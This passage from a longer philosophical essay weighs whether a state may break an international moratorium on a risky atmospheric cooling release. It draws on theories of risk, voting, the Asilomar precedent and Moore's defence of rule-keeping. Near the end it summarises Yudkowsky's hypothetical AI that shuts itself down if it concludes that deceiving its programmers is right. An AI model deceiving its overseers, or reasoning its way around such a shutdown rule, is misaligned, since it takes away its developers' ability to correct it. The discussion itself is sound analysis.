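McCarthy thinks we shouldn't want a threshold. He imagines a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour has a one in 100,000 chance of dying. If he pours it into a river, a million people each have a one in a million chance. McCarthy's intuition is that if using the pond is wrong, so is using the river. Yet if only risks of at least one in 100,000 count, using the river infringes nobody's rights. Under the same threshold, neither does the twentieth state, which exposes each person to a one in a million risk, even though the expected deaths are 8,000.

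McCarthy's own answer is that rights can be outweighed. Someone who suddenly needs a little of an absent neighbour's medicine to stay alive may take it, though he owes compensation afterwards. Following Judith Thomson, McCarthy proposes that one may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right it is. He measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm, so very little good is needed to justify a very small risk, such as the one people impose on others by driving to work.

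But probability and harm can't be all that matters. A Sunday drive for pleasure might give someone who lives by the road a one in a million chance of dying. Playing Russian roulette on that person with a million-chambered gun, for the same amount of pleasure, seems much worse. McCarthy suggests that the player's intentions make the difference. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, instead distinguishes two kinds of risk, one based on how probable a harm is and the other on what would normally happen. A fatal accident on a quiet road usually means that something has gone wrong, whereas a loaded gun that fires has worked as it should. This distinction is hard to apply to a release, because nobody knows what is normal for a deliberately altered atmosphere.

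On McCarthy's account, the state might well be allowed to go ahead. The lives saved are 12.5 times the expected deaths, and he requires only that the good be greater than the burden, "probably much greater". But the state would owe people compensation, and it should ask for their consent first unless asking would be too onerous. Since it can't ask eight billion individuals, it can ask the other governments instead. Their refusal would not automatically be a veto, because McCarthy thinks someone whose act is otherwise justified should seek consent but need not always obtain it.

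He also assumes that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences, not its actual ones. If the state imposed a risk it had no right to impose, it would have acted wrongly even if the harvests improved and nobody died.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, also begins with a right not to be exposed to risk but allows a narrower exception. Others may override the right only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic is roughly such a system, because people endanger one another by driving but each gains the freedom to travel. Charles Fried had similarly argued that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each would gain the freedom to pursue their own ends.

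A release fits this badly. Most countries can't cool the planet, so they would bear the risk without gaining any comparable freedom. People in cold countries might not benefit from the cooling either. Sharing the freedom more widely would increase the risk. If each of the twenty states took one such gamble a year, the chance of ending humanity within a century would be about 0.2 per cent, or 16 million expected deaths. Drivers can keep exchanging risks because a car accident leaves nearly everyone else alive.

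Nozick pointed out that even ordinary exchanges of risk are unfair to some people. A child who dies in a traffic accident never had the chance to drive. If a release went wrong, every child in the world would be in this position.

The state could argue that its action is to each person's advantage. If the 100,000 lives saved were spread evenly over the world, each person would gain a 12.5 in a million chance of being saved in return for a one in a million chance of being killed, which is a good trade. But Hansson's condition would also require the system to be equitable, and it is hard to call a system equitable when one state chooses the terms for everybody.

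### Paying people for the risk

Compensation might make up for some of this unfairness. Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than if the act had never happened. McCarthy compares two ways of paying it. Under the *Direct Payment Rule*, someone who imposes a risk pays everyone who bears it. Under the *Natural Lottery Rule*, he pays only those who are harmed, but pays them for the whole harm. McCarthy argues that the second rule is better for most risks. If the chance of harm is one in 10,000, the second rule requires only one payment for every 10,000 that the first requires. It also doesn't require anyone to know the probability, because a person who will be fully compensated for any harm loses nothing by bearing the risk, however large it is.

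Both advantages vanish if the harm is the end of humanity, because nobody would be left to pay or to receive the money. Nozick suggested that people could benefit from a payment due on their death by selling the right to it while alive. That works for a single death, but here the buyer would die too.

The state could still pay everyone in advance. If it values a life at ten million dollars, it would owe each person ten dollars for a one in a million risk of death, or 80 billion dollars in all. But if it underestimates the risk, it will pay too little. If the true risk were 101 in a million, as it was when the scientists' argument had a one in a hundred chance of being flawed, the state would owe each person 1,010 dollars, or about eight trillion dollars in all.

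People who negotiate in advance can ask for a share of what the other side stands to gain, whereas compensation afterwards only returns them to where they were. Nozick took this as a reason to require agreement in advance where possible. He also argued that if anyone may do frightening things to others as long as he pays compensation, people will live in fear of being next, and most of them will get nothing for that fear.

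### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Under *contractualism*, moral rules must be ones that could be justified to each person separately. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each objection has to be one person's own, so small losses to many people can't be added up to outweigh a grave loss to one. For example, it would be wrong to kill one person to spare ten million others a slight discomfort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the point is to respect each person as someone who can understand reasons and act on them.

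Contractualists disagree about how strong an objection to a risk is. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains the two main positions using the example of air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one in a million chance over a lifetime of serious injury from falling debris. *Ex ante* contractualists judge the risk before anyone is harmed. They permit air travel because each person's complaint is tiny, and being unable to fly would be a bigger loss to a passenger. *Ex post* contractualists consider the situation after the harm occurs. About ten people can be expected to be injured, and although nobody knows who they will be, each will have a complaint as serious as losing an arm, so *ex post* contractualists consider air travel wrong unless those people receive enough compensation.

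Endörfer prefers the ex post view because of the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to a piece of debris. Suppose 500,000 dollars would fully compensate him. Beforehand, a promise to pay him that sum if the debris hits him has an expected value of 50 cents. On the ex ante view, it would therefore be just as good to give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents and the injured nothing more. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents. Ex ante contractualists might reply that others would still have a duty to help him. But Endörfer argues that if that duty were generous enough to make up for his loss, the ex post view could allow air travel too, and would no longer be stricter than the ex ante view.

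In the case of the twentieth state, suppose that everyone saved is among 800 million people in hot countries. Each of them has a 125 in a million chance of being saved, while everyone in the world has a one in a million chance of being killed. A person in Norway has a much weaker complaint against a release than a person in southern Pakistan has against forbidding it, so ex ante contractualists should permit the release.

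The ex post view may be no stricter, though one would expect it to be. Endörfer gives a harm its full weight only if it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer it. Debris strikes people separately, so with ten million people at risk it is nearly certain to injure someone. A release would kill everybody or nobody, and the chance that it kills anyone is still only one in a million. The ex post view could therefore require grounding every airliner to prevent one stranger's death, yet permit a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. Endörfer was writing about routine activities and may well want a different rule for catastrophes. As it stands, though, his test doesn't account for the fact that a release could kill everyone at once, which is what makes it so alarming.

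*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, on which the strength of a complaint depends on the objective risk, not on how uncertain anyone is. If the laws of physics already determine whether this release would be fatal, the objective risk may be close to either zero or one, and "one in a million" measures only the scientists' ignorance. The proposal is partly right about the complaint, but a state can hardly act on it without knowing whether the risk is close to zero or close to one.

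### The complaint against doing nothing

Contractualists ask who could object to each option, so they have to compare the complaint against a release with the complaint of the people whom the heat will kill without one. Suppose the cooling also shifts the rains, so that 1,000 people die in droughts and 101,000 are saved from the heat. Someone dies whatever the state does, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal. Endörfer thinks that the number of people on each side may break such ties. If letting ambulances ignore traffic rules kills one person but saves two, the second person saved can object that a ban gives her life no weight. Not all contractualists accept this, but those who do should favour the release.

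A theory of rights does not clearly favour inaction, even though a state that releases nothing imposes no new risk. Much of the heat is the result of human action, and those who burned coal and oil put others at risk. The victims are therefore not merely asking for help, and may have a claim against the largest emitters as serious as anyone's claim against the twentieth state.

That claim doesn't entitle the state to endanger everybody. McCarthy allows people to use proportionate force against someone who is wrongly putting others at risk. But self-defence is a much weaker justification for harming bystanders than for harming an attacker, and a release would endanger billions of people who have emitted very little.

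There may also be a safer way to meet the claim. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk. If cooled shelters and better hospitals could save most of the 100,000, even a person who accepts the state's figures could reasonably object to the release. If nothing else would work, or the rich countries refused to pay for anything else, that objection would fail and people in the heat would have a much stronger complaint.

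### A say for everyone affected

The *all-affected principle*, from democratic theory, holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which none of these theories guarantees. For most decisions it is hard to determine who is affected, because that depends on what people decide. In this case everyone alive could die, so everyone is included.

If having a say meant having a veto, any one of eight billion people could block a release, even one that was perfectly safe and would save millions of lives. The principle that those affected should have a say is more plausible if it requires a fair procedure in which they or their representatives take part, and whose result binds the losing side. The twentieth state would violate this principle by going ahead alone. But a moratorium agreed by twenty states has a similar defect, because people in the other countries, many of them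 living in dangerous heat, had no say in it either.

The state might argue that everybody would agree to the release if they understood the figures. This is an appeal to *hypothetical consent*, which can show that a release would be reasonable to accept, but not that anyone has given the state permission. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because he would presumably agree if he were awake. If he is awake and says no, she can't appeal to what he would have said if he had been more sensible. Like the awake patient, most governments and most adults can answer for themselves.

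A consequentialist may ask why a refusal should count if it rests on a mistake. One answer is that a rule letting states override others when they are right would in practice let them do so whenever they *think* they are right. This is a good reason to ask the people affected, but it is another argument from error and no longer applies if the state is known to be right. Someone who believes in the all-affected principle for its own sake can also answer that people have an interest in not living under the power of a government they can't influence, even a wise one, just as a competent adult has an interest in making her own medical decisions.

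People not yet born can't take part in any procedure. Others can speak for them, and contractualists can take account of them by considering the reasons people in a given situation would normally have, which doesn't require consulting actual individuals. Someone born in 2100 into a ruined climate would have a strong complaint. But if a release killed everyone, later generations would never exist, and it is hard to see how people who never exist could have a complaint. A theory built on individual complaints may therefore treat the loss of humanity's future as no loss to anyone.

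### Staking the existence of humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas defended a duty that doesn't depend on anyone's complaint. In *Technology and Responsibility* he argued that modern technology had given human action a kind of ethical importance that had no precedent in traditional ethics. He wrote that earlier moral thinkers had no need to consider the distant future or even the existence of the species (passage reprinted in the University of Vienna's *Textblaetter Jonas*).

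Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which many people see as a source of the precautionary principle, gives predictions of disaster priority over predictions of benefit. His central rule, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, is that no one may ever make the existence or the essence of humanity a stake in the hazards of action. Under this rule the twentieth state must not go ahead, whatever the odds and even if every living person consents, because people may risk their own lives but not the continuation of humanity.

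The Claremont Review of Books presents the rule as a check on unlimited trust in technological progress. The rule still applies to the state, even though the state could object that it is trying to prevent deaths, which is a more urgent aim than progress. Losing 100,000 people to the heat would be terrible, but unlike the release, it would not threaten the existence of humanity.

Taken literally, though, Jonas's rule has the same problem as an absolute right against risk. It would forbid many ordinary activities, including medical research on viruses, because they have some minute chance of contributing to a global disaster. The rule also fails if both options put humanity at stake. If unchecked warming had a two in a million chance of ending humanity, and a release would remove that danger while adding its own one in a million chance, the literal rule would forbid both the release and leaving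 warming unchecked. Choosing the smaller risk would be more sensible, but the state would then have to compare probabilities again, and its choice would depend on how good its estimates are.

Consequentialists can reach a similar verdict about the original release if they count the people who would otherwise have been born. If a disaster would end or prevent 100 billion lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it means an expected loss of 100,000 lives, the same number the release would save. Eight billion of those 100 billion people are alive now, and the other 92 billion would be born in about 700 years at the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year. A consequentialist who expects humanity to last longer than that, and who thinks preventing a life is as bad as ending one, should oppose the release even though all the state's figures are correct. Many people reject the second assumption.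 Unlike Jonas, this consequentialist would accept the release if the cooling saved enough lives.

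## Putting the choice to others

A government that doubts its own estimate, or its right to act on it, can share the decision with others. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways for parties to follow the principle of conformity and remove the curse. Under the *collective deliberation model*, they pool their data and arguments before anyone acts. Under the *meta-rationality model*, each party allows for its own fallibility, for instance by raising its threshold for acting alone. Under the *moral deference model*, each party lets the group, or some rule, decide what it does.

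Moral deference requires only *deference in action*, so each party can keep its own opinion. The philosophers call this "comply in action, defy in thought". The twentieth state could keep its aircraft on the ground and still tell everyone that a release would save 92,000 lives. This is easier than changing its mind, and it also preserves the state's own judgment as useful evidence. If every state adopted what it took to be the majority's opinion, a later vote would show only what the states believed about one another.

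### Sharing data and reasons

Parties that disagree only because they have seen different evidence can settle the matter by talking. In the earlier model, if five states each act on their own estimates, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will carry out a release with a true value of −1. If they average their estimates and act only when the average is above zero, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, because independent errors largely cancel out.

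To put the choice to others, the parties have to find one another, communicate easily and be honest. Sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information at all. The scientists with the airborne form of HIV can't consult every laboratory that might make the same discovery without spreading the news of it. The parties also often still disagree after a thorough briefing.

One extreme estimate can distort an average. If four states put the value of a release at −1 and the fifth puts it at +6, the average is +0.4 and the release goes ahead, although four of the five think it harmful. A state that badly wants a release therefore has a reason to exaggerate. The states should write down their estimates before discussing them, so that one persuasive speaker doesn't lead them all into the same mistake.

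### Deferring to law or custom

If talking doesn't produce agreement, a suitable rule may already exist. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws or customs wherever the curse would disappear if everyone did so. Informal customs can be enough. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help the makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals voluntarily agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them. This meant the least cautious editor no longer decided for everybody.

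People are more likely to follow a rule they already accept than one somebody has just proposed. But few laws cover the whole world, and national laws may only shift the problem to countries, since the country with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Existing institutions can also be biased. The twentieth state is unusual because an existing rule, the moratorium, fits its case exactly.

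### Holding a vote

Without such a rule, the parties need a procedure. They could pick one party in advance and let it decide. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of a norm that only the tallest person may act. This removes the curse, because the decision no longer depends on who is most optimistic, but it gives no protection if the tallest person is wrong.

The table compares several procedures for the five states, using the same errors as before.

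| Procedure | Harmful step goes ahead (V = −1) | Good step doesn't happen (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may act, but with a raised bar | 8% | 5% |
| One party chosen in advance decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1% | 1% |

A majority vote does nearly as well as averaging and is harder to manipulate, because a wildly optimistic state still has only one vote. Condorcet's *jury theorem* (1785) explains why majorities do well. If voters judge independently and each is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five people is right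 68 per cent of the time, and one among 101 people is right about 98 per cent of the time.

The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single voter when each voter is more often wrong than right. If each of 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Voting also helps less when voters share errors. If half the variance in each state's error comes from a common source, such as a climate model they all use, the chance that a majority approves the harmful release rises from 3 to 11 per cent. Majority voting also ignores how strongly people feel, and with three or more options it can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another, as happened with the three plans in an earlier section.

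Requiring unanimity almost guarantees that no harmful release goes ahead, but it also lets any single state block a good one. A release with a value of +1 would then fail 58 per cent of the time, as often as a harmful one goes ahead when anyone may act. A four-fifths rule is a compromise. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, it is better than a simple majority only when approving a harmful release is more than about five times as bad as rejecting a good one. The difference could easily be that large when a release cannot be undone, since the states can vote again on one they have refused.

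### Imagining the vote

Sometimes no vote is possible. In 1939, Joseph Rotblat couldn't ask the world's physicists whether to reveal that a chain reaction might work, because asking would have revealed it. For such cases, Bostrom and colleagues propose that a party should act if and only if it judges that a majority of those able to act would vote in favour.

Predicting the result of a vote works as well as holding one if everyone predicts correctly. But people tend to assume that others agree with them. If each state that favours the harmful release has an even chance of wrongly imagining a majority on its side, the chance of release is 34 per cent. If such states always imagine a majority, it returns to 58 per cent.

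A state that knows only its own estimate can't do much better, because a favourable estimate is some reason to expect that others have favourable ones too. To find out whether it is unusually optimistic, it needs other evidence, such as the published work of other governments' scientists.

### Who should have a vote?

So far the voters have been the parties able to act. Outsiders can usually tell who these parties are, but limiting the vote to them may bias the result. Suppose forty states considered developing the technology for a release, and twenty gave up because they thought a release would do harm. Of the twenty that continued, eleven now want to go ahead. They win the vote by 11 to 9, but a vote of all forty would have rejected the release by 29 to 11.

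The vote could instead include everyone competent to judge, whether or not they could carry out a release. That should make the vote more accurate, but somebody has to decide who is competent, and the people who know most about a technology often work on it. The vote could also include everyone affected, since they may have a moral claim to a say. But many of them may do worse than chance on a technical question about the upper atmosphere, so the jury theorem gives no assurance that they would be right.

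Bostrom and his co-authors leave the matter open. Experts could estimate the chance of disaster, and the people affected, or their representatives, could decide whether the benefits are worth the risk. Experts would still make value judgments, though, when choosing how cautious their assumptions should be.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Parties that can't yet agree on a decision may still agree not to act until they have met. Even someone who expects to be proved right can often accept a short delay. The best-known example is the halt that molecular biologists called in 1974. A later section describes a similar debate about "mirror life".

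In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other colleagues for their opinions and then postponed that part of the experiment.

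Two years later, Herbert Boyer told a conference that a newly discovered enzyme made it possible to join DNA from different sources. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. In April 1974 he met for a day with six colleagues of his own choosing. In a letter that appeared in July, the group asked scientists throughout the world to refrain voluntarily from two types of experiment:

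- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to the DNA of other viruses or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

They did not call for a halt to all recombinant DNA research. For experiments that joined other animal DNA to plasmids, they asked only that scientists think carefully first. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen also signed the letter. This mattered because they were among the people most able to do the experiments.

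A voluntary halt does little to restrain a party that works in secret. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that everyone observed the moratorium, which may be true of scientists who worked in the open. But even before the Asilomar meeting, the Soviet Union had launched a programme to develop biological weapons using recombinant DNA, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

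### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. One working group proposed detailed safety rules, but James Watson, who had helped to call the moratorium, demanded that it be lifted without them. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which members of the working group had handled microbes that could cause an epidemic. According to Fredrickson, they admitted they had too little experience of this. They were experts in the technique but not in its dangers, which is a problem for any plan to give the vote to "the competent".

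Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, encouraged the others to develop weakened bacteria and viruses that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, so that the work could resume more safely. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits and government rules that might follow an accident, which made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers spent that night drafting a statement, and the next day Berg called for a show of hands on it. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he hadn't seen the wording. If the meeting had required unanimity, any one of them could have blocked the agreement.

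The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concluded that most of the work should resume, with precautions to match the estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and drinking, while high-risk ones needed airlocks, showers and treatment of the waste air. Scientists should still not copy DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copy toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The participants expected to revise these recommendations as they learned more.

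The next day, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for government-funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. Experience later showed that the dangers were minimal, and the restrictions loosened substantially from the end of 1978.

That doesn't prove the moratorium was a mistake. Fredrickson, who was not a detached witness because he was the NIH director in charge of the guidelines, argues that we should judge Asilomar by what people knew at the time. The halt delayed a few types of experiment by about seven months, which seems a small loss when nobody yet knew how dangerous they were. The case for the stricter rules that followed is weaker, because they lasted much longer.

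### Who was missing

Berg drew up the final list of participants himself, choosing people for their expertise or their involvement in the research. Shortly before the meeting, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Kenneth Quade, a citizen from Wisconsin, wrote to remind Berg of earlier warnings that the public should begin to discuss genetic engineering. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and asking them to continue the moratorium until the public had more of a say. The participants never formally discussed the open letter.

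No one from the group attended. One member, Jonathan King, told an interviewer that it would have been a "set-up" to have a single left-winger among 150 people. Cobb also quotes Brenner recalling that the graduate students had been very quiet in debates about the issue. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, regretted the lack of ecologists with a global view.

The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers left this out. Cobb thinks the discussion would have benefited from having Matthew Meselson there, a molecular biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons,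 but Berg does not seem to have considered inviting him.

*Trust in Science* quotes Berg as later writing that researchers had feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. This supports the critics' suspicion that scientists wanted to keep the decision to themselves. The public soon got involved anyway, through years of angry hearings, town meetings and proposed legislation, though none of the bills in Congress became law. A more open meeting might have prevented some of this anger, but its participants might also have failed to agree on anything.

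### When the assessors have a stake

People who share in a decision usually have to rely on experts, who may want a particular answer. The NIH, for example, was the main funder of recombinant DNA research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, and it also set the safety standards. A vote doesn't remove a bias that all the voters share. If working on a project raises each of five assessors' estimates by one unit, the chance that a majority will approve a release with a value of −1 is 50 per cent, compared with 3 per cent without the bias.

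*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) examines this problem in the case of the Large Hadron Collider. In 2007 CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, set up a group to assess the collider's safety. All five members were physicists from CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, wrote a paper on black holes with Giddings that was the main basis for the group's report. Giddings was expecting a visiting position at CERN. Independent experts were hard to find, because about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and many of the others know those who do.

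The reassurances also became stronger from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group, relying on their paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described the group's report as "proof" of safety.

Courts can generally stop an activity that endangers people's lives, but a judge can't check the physics of black holes. Johnson proposes that judges instead examine the experts who assessed the risk. They should ask whether the experts' careers depend on the result, and how their organisation's culture and politics might influence them. They should also consider how complicated the safety argument is, because a long argument with many debatable assumptions gives bias more chances to affect the conclusion.

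He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiments with what they say about other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall wrote that financial experts had conflicts of interest and ignored unlikely events that turned out to matter. Yet she thought it safe to rely on physicists about the collider. She admitted that relying on experts has limitations she didn't quite know how to address.

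Both tests can help a judge decide where to look harder, but Johnson accepts that neither can show that an experiment is dangerous. Randall could argue that physicists have better-tested theories than bankers. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on a safety report, called the reviews a "foregone conclusion", which Johnson treats as a sign of bias. But Ellis also said that every new worry came back to the same argument about cosmic rays, so he may have meant only that this argument had already settled the question.

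An impartial judge may still be better than biased experts. Even if her errors were twice as large as theirs, she would approve the harmful release 31 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the five biased assessors. But if opponents could sue in five countries, and any one court could stop the project, the courts would become spoilers. The twentieth state could reduce its assessors' bias by appointing people it doesn't pay, including some from countries that fear a release would bring them drought.

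### A voter who will not be bound

All these procedures depend on the parties accepting the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each cool the planet. Four agree to vote and to respect the outcome, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the others decide. It seems unfair for the fifth nation to influence the others' decision without giving up any of its freedom, so the other four may be justified in excluding it from the vote.

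Excluding the fifth nation from the vote would not make the world much safer. If it goes ahead whenever its own estimate is favourable, the chance that a release with a value of −1 takes place rises from 3 to 17 per cent, whether or not it has a vote. If it favours the release, it doesn't need the others' support. If it opposes the release, a majority requires three of the other four nations, with or without its vote.

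The other four could let a nation vote only if it promises to accept the result. This might persuade a nation that also wants a say in other decisions, such as how large a release should be or who pays for the damage, but it would not persuade one that cares only about being free to act.

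## Whether to keep the norm when one still thinks it wrong in this case

Suppose the twentieth state has taken every earlier step, and the other governments have voted to keep the moratorium. The state agrees that the moratorium is a good rule in general, but still believes that this one release would save about 92,000 lives on balance. It has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to break the rule.

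The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore would have said to keep the rule even when one thinks it wrong in a particular case. Although he judged actions by their results, he argued in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that nobody should ever break a rule that is generally useful and that people generally keep.

### Moore's argument

His main argument has four premises:

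1. Useful rules have exceptions. Nobody can show that one kind of action always has better results than the alternative, so breaking the rule will probably be best in some cases.
2. The exceptions are rare. If keeping the rule is useful in a large majority of cases, then breaking it is probably wrong in any particular case.
3. People can't reliably recognise the exceptions. They know so little about the effects of an action, and about how good or bad those effects are, that their judgment of one case can hardly outweigh the general probability.
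4. Their wishes bias them. Someone who is wondering whether to break a rule usually wants something that she would get by breaking it.

Moore concludes that there are cases where we should break the rule, but "we can never know which those cases are", and so we should never break it.

Moore adds an argument that applies even to someone who has correctly recognised an exception. A breach sets an example, and he thought other people would notice what it had in common with ordinary wrongdoing, not the special circumstances that justified it. If the twentieth state went ahead after years of careful study, another government might conclude only that a state may ignore an agreement when it feels strongly enough. People who break a rule once also find it easier to approve of breaking it again. Moore thought that society does well to punish someone even when the breach was right, because letting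 him off would encourage wrongful breaches.

Both arguments assume that people keep the rule. Moore says that where certain kinds of theft are common, one person who refrains from them may do no good. Someone who breaks with a bad common practice may also set a good example. The moratorium meets his condition as long as the other nineteen states keep to it. If half of them were already releasing particles, Moore would no longer confidently tell the twentieth to hold back.

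### How often an apparent exception is real

Moore gives no figures, but his argument depends on how common real exceptions are and how well people recognise them. Suppose that breaking a rule is right in 1 case in 1,000, and that the person deciding is a good judge who recognises 95 per cent of real exceptions and mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary cases for exceptions. In 100,000 cases, she recognises 95 of the 100 real exceptions but also mistakes 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary cases for exceptions. She is therefore right in 95 of the 5,090 cases in which she thinks she should break the rule, or about 2 per cent.

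In general, let b be the share of cases that are real exceptions, h the chance of recognising one, and f the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary case. Then:

P(real exception, given that it looks like one) = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The same judge does much better if breaking the rule is right in 1 case in 5. In 100 cases she recognises 19 of the 20 real exceptions and raises 4 false alarms, so when she thinks a case is an exception, she is right about 83 per cent of the time. The table shows results for different false alarm rates, assuming that she recognises 95 per cent of real exceptions.

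| Real exceptions | 0.1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 16% | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 98% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 in 5 | 99.6% | 83% | 54% |

Getting better at recognising real exceptions hardly helps. Even if the judge in the first example missed none of them, she would be right only about 2 per cent of the times she thought she had found one. False alarms matter far more, and wanting to break the rule is likely to cause them. A government deciding whether to trust its own judgement should therefore ask how often it has wrongly thought a breach justified. The unilateralist's curse applies to false alarms too. If each of twenty states independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one state will have one.

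### Why "never" does not follow

Someone who is probably wrong about an exception may still have good reason to act on it, because the stakes may be unequal. Let p be the chance that the exception is real, G the gain from breaking the rule if it is, and L the loss from breaking it if it isn't. Breaking the rule is better on average when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

For the judge who is right 2 per cent of the time, G has to be more than about 53 times L. Real cases can meet this demanding condition. Suppose someone smells smoke outside a neighbour's house, and there is only a 2 per cent chance that anyone inside is in danger. She should still break down the door, because the value of a life is far more than 53 times that of a door.

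Moore's main argument compares only probabilities: we should keep the rule because it is more likely to be useful in a given case than we are to be right in thinking it isn't. Yet in the next part of the chapter he writes that a smaller, likelier good is preferable to a greater, less likely one only if the difference in probability is large enough to outweigh the difference in goodness. If he had applied that principle to breaking rules, he would have had to give up his claim that we should never break them.

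Unequal stakes can also strengthen the case for keeping a rule. The twentieth state expects the release to bring a gain of 92,000 lives. Suppose that if the state is wrong, the true chance of disaster is 101 in a million, the earlier figure that allowed for a flawed safety argument. The release would then cause an expected net loss of 708,000 lives, so the state would need to be more than 88 per cent sure that this was a real exception. Even if breaking the moratorium were right in 1 case in 5, and the state mistook only 5 per cent of the other cases for exceptions, it would be just 83 per cent sure, so it should keep the moratorium even though it is probably right about the release.

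If a breach sets a bad example, the state needs to be even surer that it is right. If G and L are equal and the state is 83 per cent sure, a breach does more good than harm only if it prompts fewer than about 0.65 wrongful breaches of the same size on average. Moore offers no evidence about how readily people copy a breach. The nineteen states that voted against a release might be slow to copy one, but they might well become more willing to break other agreements.

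### Rules against one's own reasoning

A defender of "never" could reply that someone who is biased in favour of breaking a rule will also be biased when estimating p, G and L. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, makes a similar point in *Ethical Injunctions*. An *ethical injunction* is a rule not to do something even when it is the right thing to do. (In practice this means even when one's own reasoning says it is right.)

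Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an imaginary AI system whose programmers have not finished specifying its goals. They give it a rule that if it ever concludes that fooling its programmers is right, it carries out a controlled shutdown instead. A system that reaches this conclusion probably has a fault in its goals. The shutdown has to be automatic, because if the system first considered whether to shut down, it would use the same faulty goals and probably decide against it. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know how to build such a system. He uses the example to explain why people might need rules of this kind.

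One of his reasons is what he calls corrupted hardware. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* he suggests that humans may have evolved to seek power in the sincere belief that they will use it for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. If so, when seizing power *seems* good for everyone, that is weak evidence that it is. His other reason is that some kinds of action usually turn out well but occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person deciding never thought of. He calls these black swan bets, and his main example is self-deception. Someone with a comforting false belief can't foresee how it will harm her. She might, for example, find a lump one day and pray instead of going to a doctor.

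The story assumes that the twentieth state means well and expects no special advantage, so corrupted hardware may seem irrelevant to it. A real government may believe the same about itself, but a government with worse motives usually would too, so that belief is poor evidence in its favour.

A rule against acting also makes sense only if people are biased toward acting too often. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that exaggerate the harm their self-interested acts do to others. They would need the opposite rule, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. In experiments by Lewis and colleagues, people imposed risky events on a group too often, which gives some support to a rule against acting for human beings.

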